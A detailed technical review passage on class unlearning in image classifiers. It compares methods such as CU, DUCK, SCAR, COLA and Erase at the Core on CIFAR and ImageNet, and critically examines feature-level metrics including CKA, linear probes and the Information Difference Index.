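In CU's original paper, removing 2,000 images from CIFAR-10 lowered test accuracy by 8.6 points. When Khalil and colleagues compared CU with their own method, removing 5,000 images lowered it by only half a point. They started from a stronger model, trained with random crops and flips, which the original experiments left out for CIFAR-10. They also searched temperatures up to 0.2 and contrastive weights up to 2, whereas the original experiments used 0.7 and 3. A wider search might have improved CU's results further.

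Some baseline figures are hard to believe. The CU paper reports that the ViT has 84.54% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after unlearning with LCODEC, compared with only 72.72% for the original model. Lee and colleagues attribute this to incomplete unlearning, but that could at most preserve the original accuracy, not raise it by 12 points.

Another error understates the lead of CoUn, Khalil and colleagues' own method. In the comparison with half of CIFAR-10 removed, they measured NegGrad+ against the model retrained without a tenth of the data. They report an average gap of 0.90 for NegGrad+, but it would be 3.26 against the model retrained without half. With that correction, CoUn's gap is 0.40 and the next best method's is 1.22.

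## Tests on ImageNet against a retrained model

The experiments in the previous section used small images and mostly measured outputs. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025; journal version 2026) presents a larger benchmark that also examines the features. It uses a ResNet-50 and ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In the basic test, each method has to remove 100 randomly chosen classes and is compared with a model retrained on the other 900.

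Kim and colleagues tuned every method by grid search, trying many combinations of settings and keeping the best. This matters because results for SCRUB and CU varied widely when each team chose its own settings.

### Comparing features without the head

The benchmark's first measure of the features is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. CKA compares how two models arrange the same set of images. It doesn't compare their embeddings coordinate by coordinate, because coordinate 17 in one network doesn't correspond to coordinate 17 in another.

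In its simplest version, one takes the dot product of every pair of embeddings in the first model, which gives a table K with a row and a column for each image. The second model gives a table L for the same images. After centring both tables, so that every row and column averages to zero, one multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The sum is proportional to a quantity called HSIC(K, L), and

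CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) ).

(The formula in the paper differs from this standard form, apparently because of a misprint.) The result is the cosine between the two centred tables. On the scale used here, it is 100 when the arrangements are identical apart from a rotation, a shift or a uniform change of size.

CKA falls slowly as structure disappears. Suppose a model arranges 100 classes evenly, with their centres spanning 99 dimensions, and unlearning then merges the classes in pairs. The 50 merged centres span only 49, but the CKA between the two arrangements is still √(49/99), or about 70 on a scale of 0 to 100. If only one of the 99 dimensions survived, CKA would be about 10.

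The second measure is a transfer test, which freezes the encoder, discards the head and uses the embeddings to classify images from a different dataset. K-nearest neighbours (k-NN) gives each test image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. The three datasets are Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of everyday object, CUB, which has 200 species of bird, and DomainNet, which mixes photographs with sketches and paintings. The target is the retrained model's accuracy, so a higher score is not always better. An encoder that recognises birds much better than the retrained one may have kept information that unlearning should have removed.

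Kim and colleagues then condense the measurements into two scores. AGL measures how closely the model's outputs match the retrained model's, and AGR does the same for features. A perfect match scores 1 on both.

### Results for 100 random classes

The contrastive and metric-learning methods all did reasonably well on outputs, but their feature scores varied more. The last column compares these scores with the score of the original model, which would get an AGR of about 0.81 without any unlearning.

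| Method | AGL (outputs) | AGR (features) | AGR compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUCK | 0.96 | 0.85 | +0.04 |
| Relabelling | 0.94 | 0.84 | +0.03 |
| CU | 0.92 | 0.78 | −0.03 |
| SCAR | 0.87 | 0.64 | −0.17 |

By this measure, CU and SCAR left the features further from the retrained model's than before unlearning. DUCK brought them only slightly closer.

Relabelling is the simplest method in the table. It gives each forgotten image the original model's next most likely class as its label, then trains on the new labels. It came within 0.02 of DUCK on both scores and took a fraction of the running time. Similar scores are expected under neural collapse, because the class with the second-highest score is usually the one with the nearest wrong centre, which is DUCK's target. DUCK moves the image's embedding there with a distance loss, while relabelling moves it by training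 through the classification head.

An even simpler method would be to delete the head's weight vectors for the 100 forgotten classes. The model could then never predict those classes, and its accuracy on retained classes could not fall, because for images of retained classes the deletion removes only wrong answers. The embeddings would not change, so AGR would stay at 0.81, higher than CU's. A good AGL is therefore easy to achieve in class unlearning, and evaluation has to rely mainly on the feature score.

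It is uncertain how much the CKA comparison shows, because Kim and colleagues don't report the CKA between two models retrained with different seeds. That value would be below 100, and no unlearning method could be expected to exceed it. Without it, we can't tell whether the 0.04 gap between DUCK and the untouched model is a real improvement.

Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), two of whom had worked on the original benchmark, reran it with newly chosen settings in *Erase at the Core*. Their retrained ResNet-50 scored 40.9% on CUB in the test with random classes, compared with 36.9% in the first paper. The two papers may have removed different random classes, so chance in training may not explain the whole 4-point gap. But the gap is about twice the 2.1-point difference between the original model (43.0%) and the retrained one in *Erase at the Core*.

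Kim and colleagues also found that every approximate method left the features closer to the original model than to the retrained one. They regard this as a sign that the methods haven't truly forgotten. But some of this closeness arises because approximate methods start from the original model's weights and make a limited number of changes, whereas retraining starts from new random weights. Even a perfect method that altered only what the forgotten classes had contributed could end up closer to the original, because it would keep the random effects of the first training run.

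Moving a model's features further from the original's helps only if they move toward the retrained model's. Lee, Kim and Kim measured a CKA of 86 between their original and retrained models on test images of the forgotten classes. If a method changes the features in a direction unrelated to retraining, the similarities multiply, so a model with a CKA of 90 to the original would have one of about 78 to the retrained model, down from 86 before unlearning. Something like this may have happened to CU.

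SCAR's low feature score comes from a test in which Kim and colleagues ran the method with retained images instead of the unrelated pictures it was designed to use. Lee, Kim and Kim, who list a weight for distillation on unrelated pictures among their settings for SCAR, got quite different results. The features barely changed, with a CKA of 97 to the original, and all three transfer scores were within five points of the retrained model's. SCAR still recognised about 5% of test images from the forgotten classes. The damage in Kim and colleagues' benchmark therefore probably came from the setup and not from the metric-learning loss.

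### Collapse under gradient ascent and random labels

Gradient ascent, random labelling and SalUn damaged the embedding space far more. Their CKA to the retrained model was about 5 to 10, which means their embeddings were arranged almost nothing like the retrained model's. Random labelling gives each image in the forget set a random wrong label. SalUn usually does the same but updates only the weights most involved with the forget set.

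Relabelling forgotten images to the next most likely class requires much smaller changes to the encoder, which all the classes share, than giving them random labels. An ImageNet class has up to 1,300 training images. If each gets a random label from the 900 retained classes, most of those labels go to only one or two images. One photograph of a Rottweiler may be labelled a teapot and the next a suspension bridge. As long as the encoder puts all Rottweilers in one cluster, the model can do no better than give each label a probability of 1/900. Each image therefore still pushes at nearly full strength towards its own label, and neighbouring images push in different directions. Relabelling to the next most likely class would send most of the Rottweilers to a similar breed.

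Lee, Kim and Kim saw the same kind of collapse when they repeated the experiment for random labelling and SalUn. They used ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a small vision transformer.

| Network and method | Test accuracy, retained classes | Office-Home (k-NN) | CUB (k-NN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, retrained | 77.62% | 78.33% | 40.92% |
| ResNet-50, random labelling | 8.98% | 41.74% | 6.96% |
| ResNet-50, SalUn | 35.89% | 46.44% | 9.97% |
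| Swin-T, retrained | 79.85% | 87.84% | 74.39% |
| Swin-T, random labelling | 5.96% | 67.55% | 55.00% |
| Swin-T, SalUn | 6.78% | 67.43% | 55.22% |

The damage is severe but not complete. The ResNet-50 scored 7% on CUB's 200 species, where guessing would score 0.5%. The two Swin-T models misclassified more than 90% of test images from the retained classes, yet over half the birds could still be identified from their embeddings. Much of what the encoder had learned evidently survived, but in an arrangement the classification head could no longer use. Kim and colleagues write that some methods "completely degrade the representational quality" of the model, which is too strong for these two models.

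The damage also depends on scale or settings, and tests on CIFAR-100 alone would not have revealed it. When Lee, Kim and Kim removed ten of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100 from a ResNet-50, accuracy on the retained classes was 75.92% after random labelling and 75.54% after SalUn, against 75.88% for the retrained model. Both methods instead forgot too little, and their models still recognised 19% and 24% of test images from the removed classes.

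Lee, Kim and Kim's tuning of the methods may have made matters worse. They kept the settings with the best overall score, and a low CKA to the original model raises that score. Ruining the features lowers this CKA to almost nothing, so the tuning could have favoured destructive settings. SalUn's overall score on ImageNet was 59.6, about three times that of DELETE, a distillation method that kept retained accuracy at 77%. Comparing the features with those of the retrained model, as Kim and colleagues do, avoids this particular mistake.

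### Removing classes that resemble the downstream data

Removing 100 random classes leaves most of the classes that are useful for the transfer datasets, including many kinds of bird. Kim and colleagues therefore added a harder test, which removes the ImageNet classes most similar to a downstream dataset. For CUB, these are mostly bird-like classes. A model retrained without them should be noticeably worse at telling birds apart, and so should any model that has really forgotten them.

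CU did badly here. Its feature score dropped, which the paper's text contrasts with an output score that stayed high. The appendix shows otherwise. CU's AGL, 0.92 for random classes, fell to 0.69 when the removed classes resembled Office-Home and to 0.49 when they resembled CUB. It held up only for DomainNet, at 0.90. Accuracy scores would thus have revealed the problem in two of the three cases. (The same appendix gives SCAR an AGR of 0.94, probably a misprint for 0.64.)

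The failure occurred with 100 removed classes but not with 200 or 300, so the number of classes alone can't explain it. Kim and colleagues also reused the settings they had found for random classes without tuning them again. CU's class loss may explain why those settings failed. As calculated earlier, it pulls every retained image towards the average forgotten embedding. With 1,000 evenly spaced classes, the average of 100 random centres has a length of only 0.09, because the centres largely cancel out. If the removed classes are similar, with an average cosine of 0.3 between their centres, the average has a length of 0.55 and the pull on the retained data is about six times as strong. Cross-entropy may be able to hold the retained classes in place against the weaker pull but not the stronger one. Removing 200 or 300 classes brings in less similar ones, which shortens the average again.

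This calculation assumes centred embeddings, but real ones are skewed towards a common direction, so the contrast would be smaller. Later experiments still suggest that the settings caused CU's collapse. When Lee, Kim and Kim removed the 100 classes most similar to CUB using newly searched settings, CU no longer collapsed.

| Model | Test accuracy, forgotten classes | Test accuracy, retained classes | CUB (k-NN) |
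|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.04% | 75.92% | 43.00% |
| Retrained | 0.00% | 74.27% | 22.82% |
| CU | 0.00% | 73.49% | 46.73% |
| DUCK | 0.08% | 70.89% | 29.09% |
| SCAR | 29.92% | 75.68% | 40.63% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.42% | 75.58% | 37.23% |

Retraining lowered the encoder's CUB score by 20 points, so this test has a much clearer target than the test with random classes. CU closely matched the retrained model's outputs, preserving performance on the retained classes and never predicting a forgotten one. But its embeddings showed no forgetting on CUB, where they identified birds slightly better than the original model's did.

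CU's formula may explain this too. In the class version, the loss moves the embedding of every forgotten image by the same vector. If the embeddings could move freely, all the birds would shift together and the distances between them would stay the same. The k-NN test depends only on those distances, so its result would not change. A CKA measured on the forgotten images alone would not change either, because centring removes the shift. This no longer holds exactly when embeddings are rescaled to length one or when images share the network's weights, but nothing in the loss specifically erases differences between species.

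DUCK sends different birds to different centres, which breaks up their arrangement more. On CUB, it got within about six points of the retrained model, much closer than pseudo-labelling, a method related to the relabelling in the first benchmark, but its retained accuracy was nearly five points lower than pseudo-labelling's. DUCK and relabelling tied on random classes, but they therefore may not tie when forgetting should change the features most.

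### Two explanations

Kim and colleagues offer one explanation for the methods that change the features too little and another for those that ruin them.

According to the first, successful methods mainly change the last layer. High similarity to the original model's features is good evidence that the encoder changed little. Changes to the head could also account for most of the forgetting, because cross-entropy on retained images never rewards the model for predicting a forgotten class and so steadily pushes that class's weight vector away from the retained embeddings. As a result, forgotten images that resemble retained ones lose their old label even if their embeddings don't change.

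CKA can't measure how much of the forgetting is due to the head, though. A small change in the encoder can move an image's embedding across a decision boundary while barely changing the overall arrangement of embeddings. The head's share matters for DUCK and CU because their forget terms act on the encoder and don't depend on the head. A direct test would combine the unlearned model's encoder with the original model's head. If the combined model recognised the forgotten classes again, the change must have been mostly in the head.

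The other explanation is that collapse comes from losses with no lower bound. This fits gradient ascent but not random labelling, which minimises cross-entropy, a loss that cannot go below zero, yet damaged the features about as badly. CU's loss also has a lower bound when the embeddings have length one, and CU still failed on the classes most similar to CUB. A lower bound therefore does not seem to be enough to prevent collapse. The balance between how strongly the forget term disturbs the shared encoder and how strongly the retained classes are held in place explains more of these cases.

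That balance may also explain why CU lost less accuracy on ImageNet than on Mini-ImageNet, where it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 12 points. In the ImageNet rerun by Lee, Kim and Kim, CU kept 75.5% accuracy after removing 100 random classes, two points below retraining. For evenly spaced classes, the pull on the retained data is stronger than the pull on the forgotten data by the ratio of retained to forgotten classes. That ratio was 99 with one of Mini-ImageNet's 100 classes removed, but 9 with 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 removed. The networks were also trained and tuned differently, which may account for some of the difference in accuracy loss.

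All the results concern class unlearning. The benchmark does not test the removal of individual images, for which deleting a few weight vectors from the head would be useless.

### Swin-T and ConvNeXt

Kim and colleagues extended the benchmark to Swin-T and to ConvNeXt, a convolutional network whose design borrows from transformers. The retrained models for these two are weaker references than the one for ResNet-50 because they start from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes nearly all the classes in ImageNet-1K. They are retrained only by fine-tuning those weights on the 900 retained classes, so their encoders have already been trained on classes that a reference model should never have seen.

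The effect is visible in the rerun by Lee, Kim and Kim, who started their Swin-T the same way. The original and retrained models both scored 74.39% on CUB. Jang, Lee and colleagues found more generally in *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) that retraining from a pretrained checkpoint doesn't remove robust features inherited from pretraining. A method can therefore match such a reference and still leave much of the information about the forgotten classes in the network.

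The Swin-T results are still useful for measuring damage.

| Method on Swin-T | Test accuracy, retained classes | Office-Home (k-NN) | CUB (k-NN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 79.85% | 87.84% | 74.39% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 76.76% | 86.12% | 70.82% |
| CU | 76.23% | 82.57% | 64.25% |
| DUCK | 67.87% | 78.10% | 53.01% |
| SCAR | 0.11% | 1.95% | 0.34% |

All of SCAR's scores are close to chance. Unlike the models damaged by random labels, its encoder had lost almost everything useful, and no result in either paper is closer to complete collapse. A metric-learning loss with a distance as its target can therefore destroy the whole embedding space. Lee, Kim and Kim list only one learning rate for each method, so they may have used a rate chosen for ResNet-50 on a transformer that needed a smaller one. DUCK, which had the highest learning rate, lost 12 points on the retained classes and 21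 on CUB. CU did less harm than SCAR or DUCK, but pseudo-labelling again did the least.

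## What the features still reveal about forgotten classes

A model can lose the ability to name a class and still group its images together. Lee, Kim and Kim took a photograph of a Rottweiler, one of the 100 ImageNet classes they had removed, and searched for the image with the closest embedding. It was another Rottweiler both in the original model and in the model retrained without any Rottweilers. Training on the 900 other classes, many of them dog breeds, had evidently taught the encoder enough to group Rottweilers together. Any test of what the features reveal about a forgotten class therefore has to account for how much a retrained model's features reveal.

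### Retraining only the last layer

The simplest test is the linear probe. The tester freezes the encoder, discards the classifier head and trains a new one on examples of every class, including the forgotten one. If the forgotten class is trucks and the new head recognises trucks it wasn't trained on, the embeddings still separate trucks from the other classes, whatever the old head predicted.

This can happen even when the forgotten trucks seem to have merged with the automobiles. Suppose the centres of the two clusters differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of 100 independent coordinates. The clusters overlap almost completely on any one coordinate, but across all 100 their centres are two standard deviations apart, so a flat boundary halfway between them classifies 84% of the images correctly. The old head doesn't use these differences because unlearning didn't train it to.

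Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, built a deliberately extreme case. Their "head distillation" freezes the encoder of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and trains only the head to match the original model's outputs with the forgotten class removed. The method took 6.2 seconds, and its result on a membership attack was closer to the retrained model's than those of five established methods, although the embeddings hadn't changed.

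Jeon and colleagues then gave several unlearned models new heads, which they trained on a random 2% of the data. A new head recognised at most 41% of test images from the forgotten class with the retrained model's encoder, but more than 82% with encoders from SalUn, random labelling and a distillation method called Bad-T.

The gap shrinks when the probe gets more data. After unlearning one class, Gao and colleagues trained a new head on the full dataset as their probe. The table gives the new head's accuracy on test images of that class. With their own heads, all the models except the original scored at most 0.2% on those images.

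| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.02% | 75.00% |
| Retrained | 77.35% | 85.20% |
| Random labelling | 92.49% | 79.00% |
| SalUn | 92.57% | 77.80% |
| SCRUB | 74.79% | 72.40% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09% | 67.20% |

On CIFAR-100, the probe was more accurate on the forgotten class when the encoder was trained without that class than when it was trained with it. False alarms may explain this. The forgotten class has no compact cluster in the retrained model, so the probe may assign it a large region that also contains images from the retained classes. The probe's accuracy on the retained classes was 74.09%, about two points below that of the model's own head. That gap is about 190 test images, and the forgotten class has only 100. If the probe assigned all 190 to the forgotten class, about seven in ten of its predictions of that class would be wrong. Probe accuracy on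 the forgotten class is therefore hard to interpret without the probe's accuracy on the retained classes.

On easy data, the probe's accuracy is nearly the same for the original and retrained models. In *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), a new last layer correctly classified 97.5% of handwritten threes with the original encoder and 95.3% with one trained without threes. A recovery test from *OPC* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2025) separated the two models much more clearly. The test fits a single linear map from the unlearned model's embeddings to the original model's. With this map, accuracy on threes was 97.1% for the original model, 84.1% after fine-tuning and 58.6% after retraining.

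Attacks that relearn a class also need to be compared against models retrained without that class. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) describes an attack that works without the original training data. On retrained CIFAR-10 models, it raised accuracy on the missing class from zero to 12% for automobiles and 54% for deer. Recovering some accuracy on a forgotten class therefore doesn't by itself show that an unlearning method failed.

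### Forgetting in the head

Gao and colleagues traced much of the apparent forgetting to the classification head. For each class, they scaled the weight vector and the centre of its features (measured from the overall mean) to length one, then took the distance between them. This distance is 0 when the two point the same way and 2 when they are opposite, and it should be close to 0 under neural collapse. After unlearning, it stayed small for the retained classes and grew for the forgotten one. With random labelling, forget accuracy fell to zero within the first few updates, while probe accuracy hardly changed throughout the run.

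With the encoder frozen, NegGrad+, random labelling, SalUn and SCRUB all still brought forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero. Each also kept slightly more accuracy on the retained classes than when it could change the whole network.

Their remedy sets each class's weight vector in the head, including the forgotten class's, to the class centre, and freezes the head while the unlearning loss trains the encoder. It recomputes the centres after every epoch. Forget accuracy can then fall only if the embeddings move relative to the centres, so even ordinary cross-entropy behaves much like a metric-learning loss.

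The effect depends heavily on the method. UNSIR, which first damages the model with artificial noise images and then repairs it, improved most. On CIFAR-10, the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 85% to 31%, while accuracy on the retained classes stayed at about 92%. Under the same constraint, SalUn hardly forgot the class, since its own head still recognised 78% of it. Gao and colleagues write that their modified methods consistently reveal less than the retrained model, but this holds in only 19 of the 30 comparisons they report. Revealing less than the retrained model also isn't necessarily a success. UNSIR's 31% is far below the retrained model's 77%, so the encoder has probably lost general features that would help recognise the class even without training on it.

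The head can also suppress a class through its bias, a constant that it adds to each class's score. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, found that several methods made the forgotten class's bias strongly negative. To measure changes in the features instead, they define the selectivity of a layer as

(AUC_original − AUC_unlearned) − (ACC_original − ACC_unlearned).

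Selectivity is the drop in AUC minus the drop in ACC, where AUC measures how well a linear probe separates forgotten images from retained ones, and ACC is a probe's accuracy at telling the retained classes apart. If AUC falls by 18 points and ACC by 5, selectivity is 13. Blocking the forgotten class from the model's output changes neither term, so its selectivity is zero. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it left forget accuracy at 0% and retained accuracy at 86.82%, slightly above the retrained model's 85.96%.

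Hatami and colleagues measured selectivity in a five-layer network that had to forget cats and dogs. Existing methods scored near or below zero, meaning they damaged the retained classes at least as much as they hid the forgotten ones. The retrained network scored much higher, and DAMP, the method Hatami and colleagues propose, came closest to it. At each of five depths, DAMP finds the part of the forgotten class's mean that no combination of retained class means can reproduce, then makes the next layer less sensitive to that direction. The edits get stronger with depth. POUR's projection is similar, but it removes the forgotten class's whole direction, and only at the end of the encoder. DAMP can also seriously harm the retained classes. When it removed 5% of the classes in Tiny ImageNet from the five-layer network, retained accuracy fell to 34.68%, compared with 54.69% after retraining.

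Neither Gao and colleagues nor Hatami and colleagues tested a contrastive or metric-learning method. Hatami and colleagues cite the SCAR paper for one of their baselines, but that baseline only distils the original model and pushes the outputs for forgotten images towards a uniform distribution. Because it uses none of SCAR's distances, its 36% forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 is not evidence about SCAR.

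### The Information Difference Index

Jeon and colleagues' index, IDI, replaces the accuracy of a probe with an amount of information. Let Y be 1 for an image from the forget set and 0 for any other, and let Z be the image's features at some layer. The mutual information I(Z; Y) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y that comes from knowing Z. If one image in ten belongs to the forget set, it can be at most 0.47 bits. Adding over several layers, the index is

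IDI = Σ [ I(unlearned) − I(retrained) ] / Σ [ I(original) − I(retrained) ].

If the three sums were 1.0 for the original, 0.8 for the retrained model and 0.9 for the unlearned one, IDI would be 0.5. An IDI of 0 means the unlearned model matches the retrained model on this measure, and 1 means it matches the original, so head distillation scores 1. A negative value means the unlearned model's features reveal less about the forgotten classes than the retrained model's do.

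Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so Jeon and colleagues estimate it with a contrastive loss. They freeze the network up to the chosen layer, replace the later layers with untrained ones, and train these to match each image's features with the correct value of Y. A better match gives a higher estimate. This is in effect a probe with several layers instead of one, applied at several depths. For ResNet-50 they use the last three blocks, because the original and retrained models hardly differ before that.

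Jeon and colleagues warn that a low IDI can also come from ruined features. An untrained network scores −1.281 on CIFAR-10 and −2.955 on CIFAR-100. These scores also show how much of the information about forgotten classes comes from general features. On CIFAR-10, the original model scores 2.281 above the untrained network and the retrained model scores 1.281 above it, so retraining leaves 56% of the information that the original's features reveal beyond an untrained network's. On CIFAR-100, it leaves 75%.

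### Collapsing the features on purpose

To reduce this information, Jeon and colleagues propose COLA ("collapse and align"). The first phase trains the encoder on the retain set with the supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together. As the retained clusters tighten, the forgotten images should fall into them. The second phase adds a new head and trains the whole network on the retain set with cross-entropy. Like CoUn, COLA doesn't use the forget set, but it tightens the retained clusters, whereas CoUn loosens them. When the images to forget are chosen at random and share their classes with retained images, a variant of COLA does use the forget set and gives each image in it its second most likely label.

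COLA worked very well in its original tests. After removing one CIFAR-10 class, it had an IDI of 0.010, compared with 0.671 for fine-tuning. After removing five ImageNet classes, it had an IDI of 0.040 and a test accuracy of 76.15%, against 75.88% for the retrained model. Fine-tuning already reached an IDI of 0.102 in that test, so COLA had less room to improve on it. When Lee, Kim and Kim removed 100 ImageNet classes, however, COLA's IDI was 0.867, the highest of the nine methods they compared with their own. They ran COLA for only three epochs in total, which may have been too few for such a large forget set.

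One-point contraction (OPC) pulls the embeddings of all forgotten images to a single point. Jung and colleagues call this deep forgetting, and they call forgetting shallow when a model changes only its responses. No head can tell apart images that have the same embedding, so if the forget set contains several classes, the differences between them disappear. Jung and colleagues report that OPC also resists attempts to restore the lost accuracy or to reconstruct forgotten images from the model's gradients.

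Contraction doesn't hide a single forgotten class, though. If every truck is at one point and no retained image is near it, a new head can learn to label that point "truck". This works even if the point is the origin, in the middle of the retained clusters. A head that gives trucks a zero weight vector and a small positive bias will predict "truck" there and a retained class everywhere else. Perfect contraction to a point away from the retained data would also leave the information measured by IDI at its maximum, because the point identifies the forget set exactly. To lower IDI, a method has to mix forgotten images with retained ones.

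### Unlearning at four depths

Lee, Kim and Kim's method, Erase at the Core (EC), tries to achieve this mixing throughout the network. CU applies its loss only to the final embedding. EC applies both CU's loss and cross-entropy after each of the four stages of a ResNet-50:

The loss is L = Σ w_l ( 1.5 L_CU + 1.5 L_CE ), where the weights w_l are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 from the first stage to the last.

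The CU loss is the version for forgetting whole classes, and it simply pulls forgotten and retained embeddings together. The weights grow with depth because early layers mostly detect simple patterns that all classes share, while later layers detect class-specific features.

Early features are far from a class prediction, so EC attaches an auxiliary module after each of the first three stages. The modules have three, two and one convolutional blocks respectively, each followed by a small classifier. The last stage uses the network's own head. Before unlearning, Lee, Kim and Kim train the blocks for 80 epochs on the full dataset with the supervised contrastive loss while the original network stays frozen. They discard the modules afterwards. This preparation adds substantial training to the 182 epochs used for the original network.

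The table gives their results for 100 random ImageNet classes. CKA compares each model with the original on test images of the forgotten classes. The IDI values are absolute, as in the paper.

| Model | Test accuracy, retained classes | CKA to the original | Absolute IDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.47% | 100 | 1.000 |
| Retrained | 77.62% | 86.19 | 0.000 |
| SCAR | 77.21% | 96.95 | 0.774 |
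| COLA | 73.77% | 89.28 | 0.867 |
| DUCK | 72.34% | 90.15 | 0.538 |
| CU | 75.49% | 69.52 | 0.403 |
| EC | 73.84% | 38.68 | 0.051 |

EC reduced IDI to almost zero, but its retained accuracy was 1.7 points lower than CU's. Supervision at several depths helped other losses much less, lowering IDI only from 0.538 to 0.511 for DUCK and from 0.867 to 0.846 for COLA.

The result is also sensitive to settings. When Lee, Kim and Kim tried six other combinations of weights, absolute IDI rose to between 0.074 and 0.328. Transfer to Office-Home suffered more. EC's embeddings gave 76.83% accuracy with the chosen weights, close to the retrained model's 78.33%, but between 61% and 71% with the other six.

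Absolute IDI values don't show whether a method left too much information or destroyed too much. On Swin-T, SCAR has an absolute IDI of 6.132. Its encoder had lost nearly everything useful, so the true value is almost certainly negative. CU's 1.451 on the same network could be positive or negative. Values this large are possible because the original and retrained Swin-T share their pretraining. Their features therefore probably contain similar amounts of information about the forgotten classes, which makes the denominator of IDI small.

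In the ablation study, EC's IDI was negative (−0.233) without the auxiliary modules. Lee, Kim and Kim read this as over-forgetting and conclude that the modules prevent overly aggressive drift in the features. The over-forgetting reading follows from the definition of the index, but CKA contradicts the conclusion about drift. CKA to the original was 63.07 without the modules and 38.68 with them, so the features of forgotten images drifted further with the modules. Retained accuracy was nearly the same, at 73.48% without them and 73.84% with them. The modules apparently changed what kind of information the features lost.

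### Why CKA and IDI disagree

Lee, Kim and Kim count a lower CKA similarity to the original model as better. But their retrained model scores 86.19 and EC scores much lower, so EC moved the features of forgotten images much further from the original than retraining did. When measured with IDI, EC almost matches retraining.

Both can hold because this CKA compares only how images of forgotten classes are arranged relative to each other, while IDI depends on how well the features separate forgotten images from retained ones. Suppose a model has to forget Rottweilers and Dobermanns. Retraining might leave both among the remaining dogs, while another method puts the Rottweilers among lorries and the Dobermanns among teapots. If the forgotten images are equally hard to tell from their new neighbours in both cases, IDI is the same, but CKA to the original is much lower in the second case because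 two breeds that used to be close together are now far apart.

The CKA scores limit how closely EC can match the retrained model. CKA is a cosine, so the scores correspond to angles of about 67 degrees between EC and the original model and 30 degrees between the retrained model and the original. The angle between EC and the retrained model is therefore at least 37 degrees, which means their CKA is at most 80. The original model's CKA with the retrained model is 86, so by this measure, EC moved the arrangement of the forgotten images further from the retrained model's. For CU, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 96, which doesn't show whether CU moved the arrangement closer or further away.

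The paper's overall score is higher when CKA is lower. By this formula, the retrained model would score only about 57, below SalUn as well as CU (70.68) and EC (85.75).

### What happens to the birds

The transfer tests give conflicting results for CU. In Lee, Kim and Kim's experiment with random classes, CU's embeddings identified 50.42% of the birds in CUB, compared with 40.92% for the retrained model. In the earlier benchmark by Kim and colleagues, CU scored 33.9% and the retrained model 36.9%. The first result suggests that CU left too much bird knowledge in the encoder, and the second that it removed too much. The retrained models differ by only 4 points and the CU models by 16.5, so CU's settings are a more likely cause than the choice of random classes. The 50.42% is also well above the original model's 43.00%, so this version of CU must have changed the features in ways that have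 little to do with forgetting.

In the harder test, which removes the 100 ImageNet classes most similar to CUB, neither feature score reflected how well birds could still be identified from EC's embeddings. EC had a CKA to the original of 77.89, close to the retrained model's 78.65, and an absolute IDI of 0.203. Both scores suggest that EC came fairly close to retraining. But bird identification accuracy with its embeddings was 45.46%, about twice the retrained model's 22.82% and slightly above the original's 43.00%. COLA had a much worse IDI of 0.802, but its accuracy of 28.88% was closer to the retrained model's.

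IDI misses this because it gives all 100 forgotten classes the same label. An encoder can mix forgotten birds with retained animals so thoroughly that no one can tell which images belong to the forget set, and still separate one bird species from another. CU's class loss does nothing specific to erase differences between species, and EC applies the same loss at four depths. A linear probe trained to tell the 100 classes apart would detect these differences, but Lee, Kim and Kim report no such probe for EC.

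## Damage to the classes nearest the forgotten ones

Most of the results so far give accuracy on the retained classes as a single average. When a model forgets one class of CIFAR-100, 99 remain. If one of them loses 30 points and the others lose nothing, the average falls by only 0.3 points, hardly more than the difference between two training runs. Such uneven damage is likely because similar classes share many features. A change that moves the embeddings of trucks will probably disturb those of automobiles more than those of frogs.

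Four studies from 2026 are relevant to this kind of damage. None tests a contrastive loss or a loss that moves forgotten images to the nearest wrong class, so their results apply to CU, DUCK and SCAR only indirectly.

### Which images lose accuracy

A drop in accuracy isn't always damage from unlearning, since retraining without the forget set can also cause one. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) unlearned 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images, and accuracy on test images of cats fell from 78.3% to 68.9%, the largest drop of any class. They suspect that unlearning disturbed features near the class boundaries, but retraining without those images lowered accuracy on cats further, to 67.4%.

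Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, avoid this problem by comparing the unlearned model's predictions with the retrained model's, image by image. They rank all other images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to the average forgotten embedding, then divide them into bins. For each bin, they subtract the unlearned model's accuracy from the retrained model's, and do the same with the probability each model assigns to the correct class.

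They first removed the nines from a set of handwritten digits. The closer another digit's embeddings were to those of the nines, the more accuracy it tended to lose relative to retraining, both with gradient ascent and with random labels. In their main experiment, they removed half of the 500 couch images in CIFAR-100 from a ResNet-56. The table gives accuracy on all retained classes together and on couches alone.

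| Method | Retained training images | Retained training couches | Test images | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.9% | 99.7% | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 71.5% | 32.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 69.6% | 31.0% |
| Random labels | 94.6% | 88.2% | 67.9% | 50.2% |
| AMUN | 94.3% | 87.0% | 72.6% | 54.4% |
| Local teacher | 99.4% | 97.4% | 70.8% | 43.0% |

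Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would differ without the forget set and changes them accordingly. The resulting model classified almost all the retained images correctly but misclassified a quarter of the remaining couches, which made up 0.5% of the retained images and about a third of the errors on them. When Dolgova and Stich removed 90% of the couches, the model recognised only 17.6% of the rest, compared with 98.8% for the retrained model. Its average accuracy on the retain set was still 97.8%.

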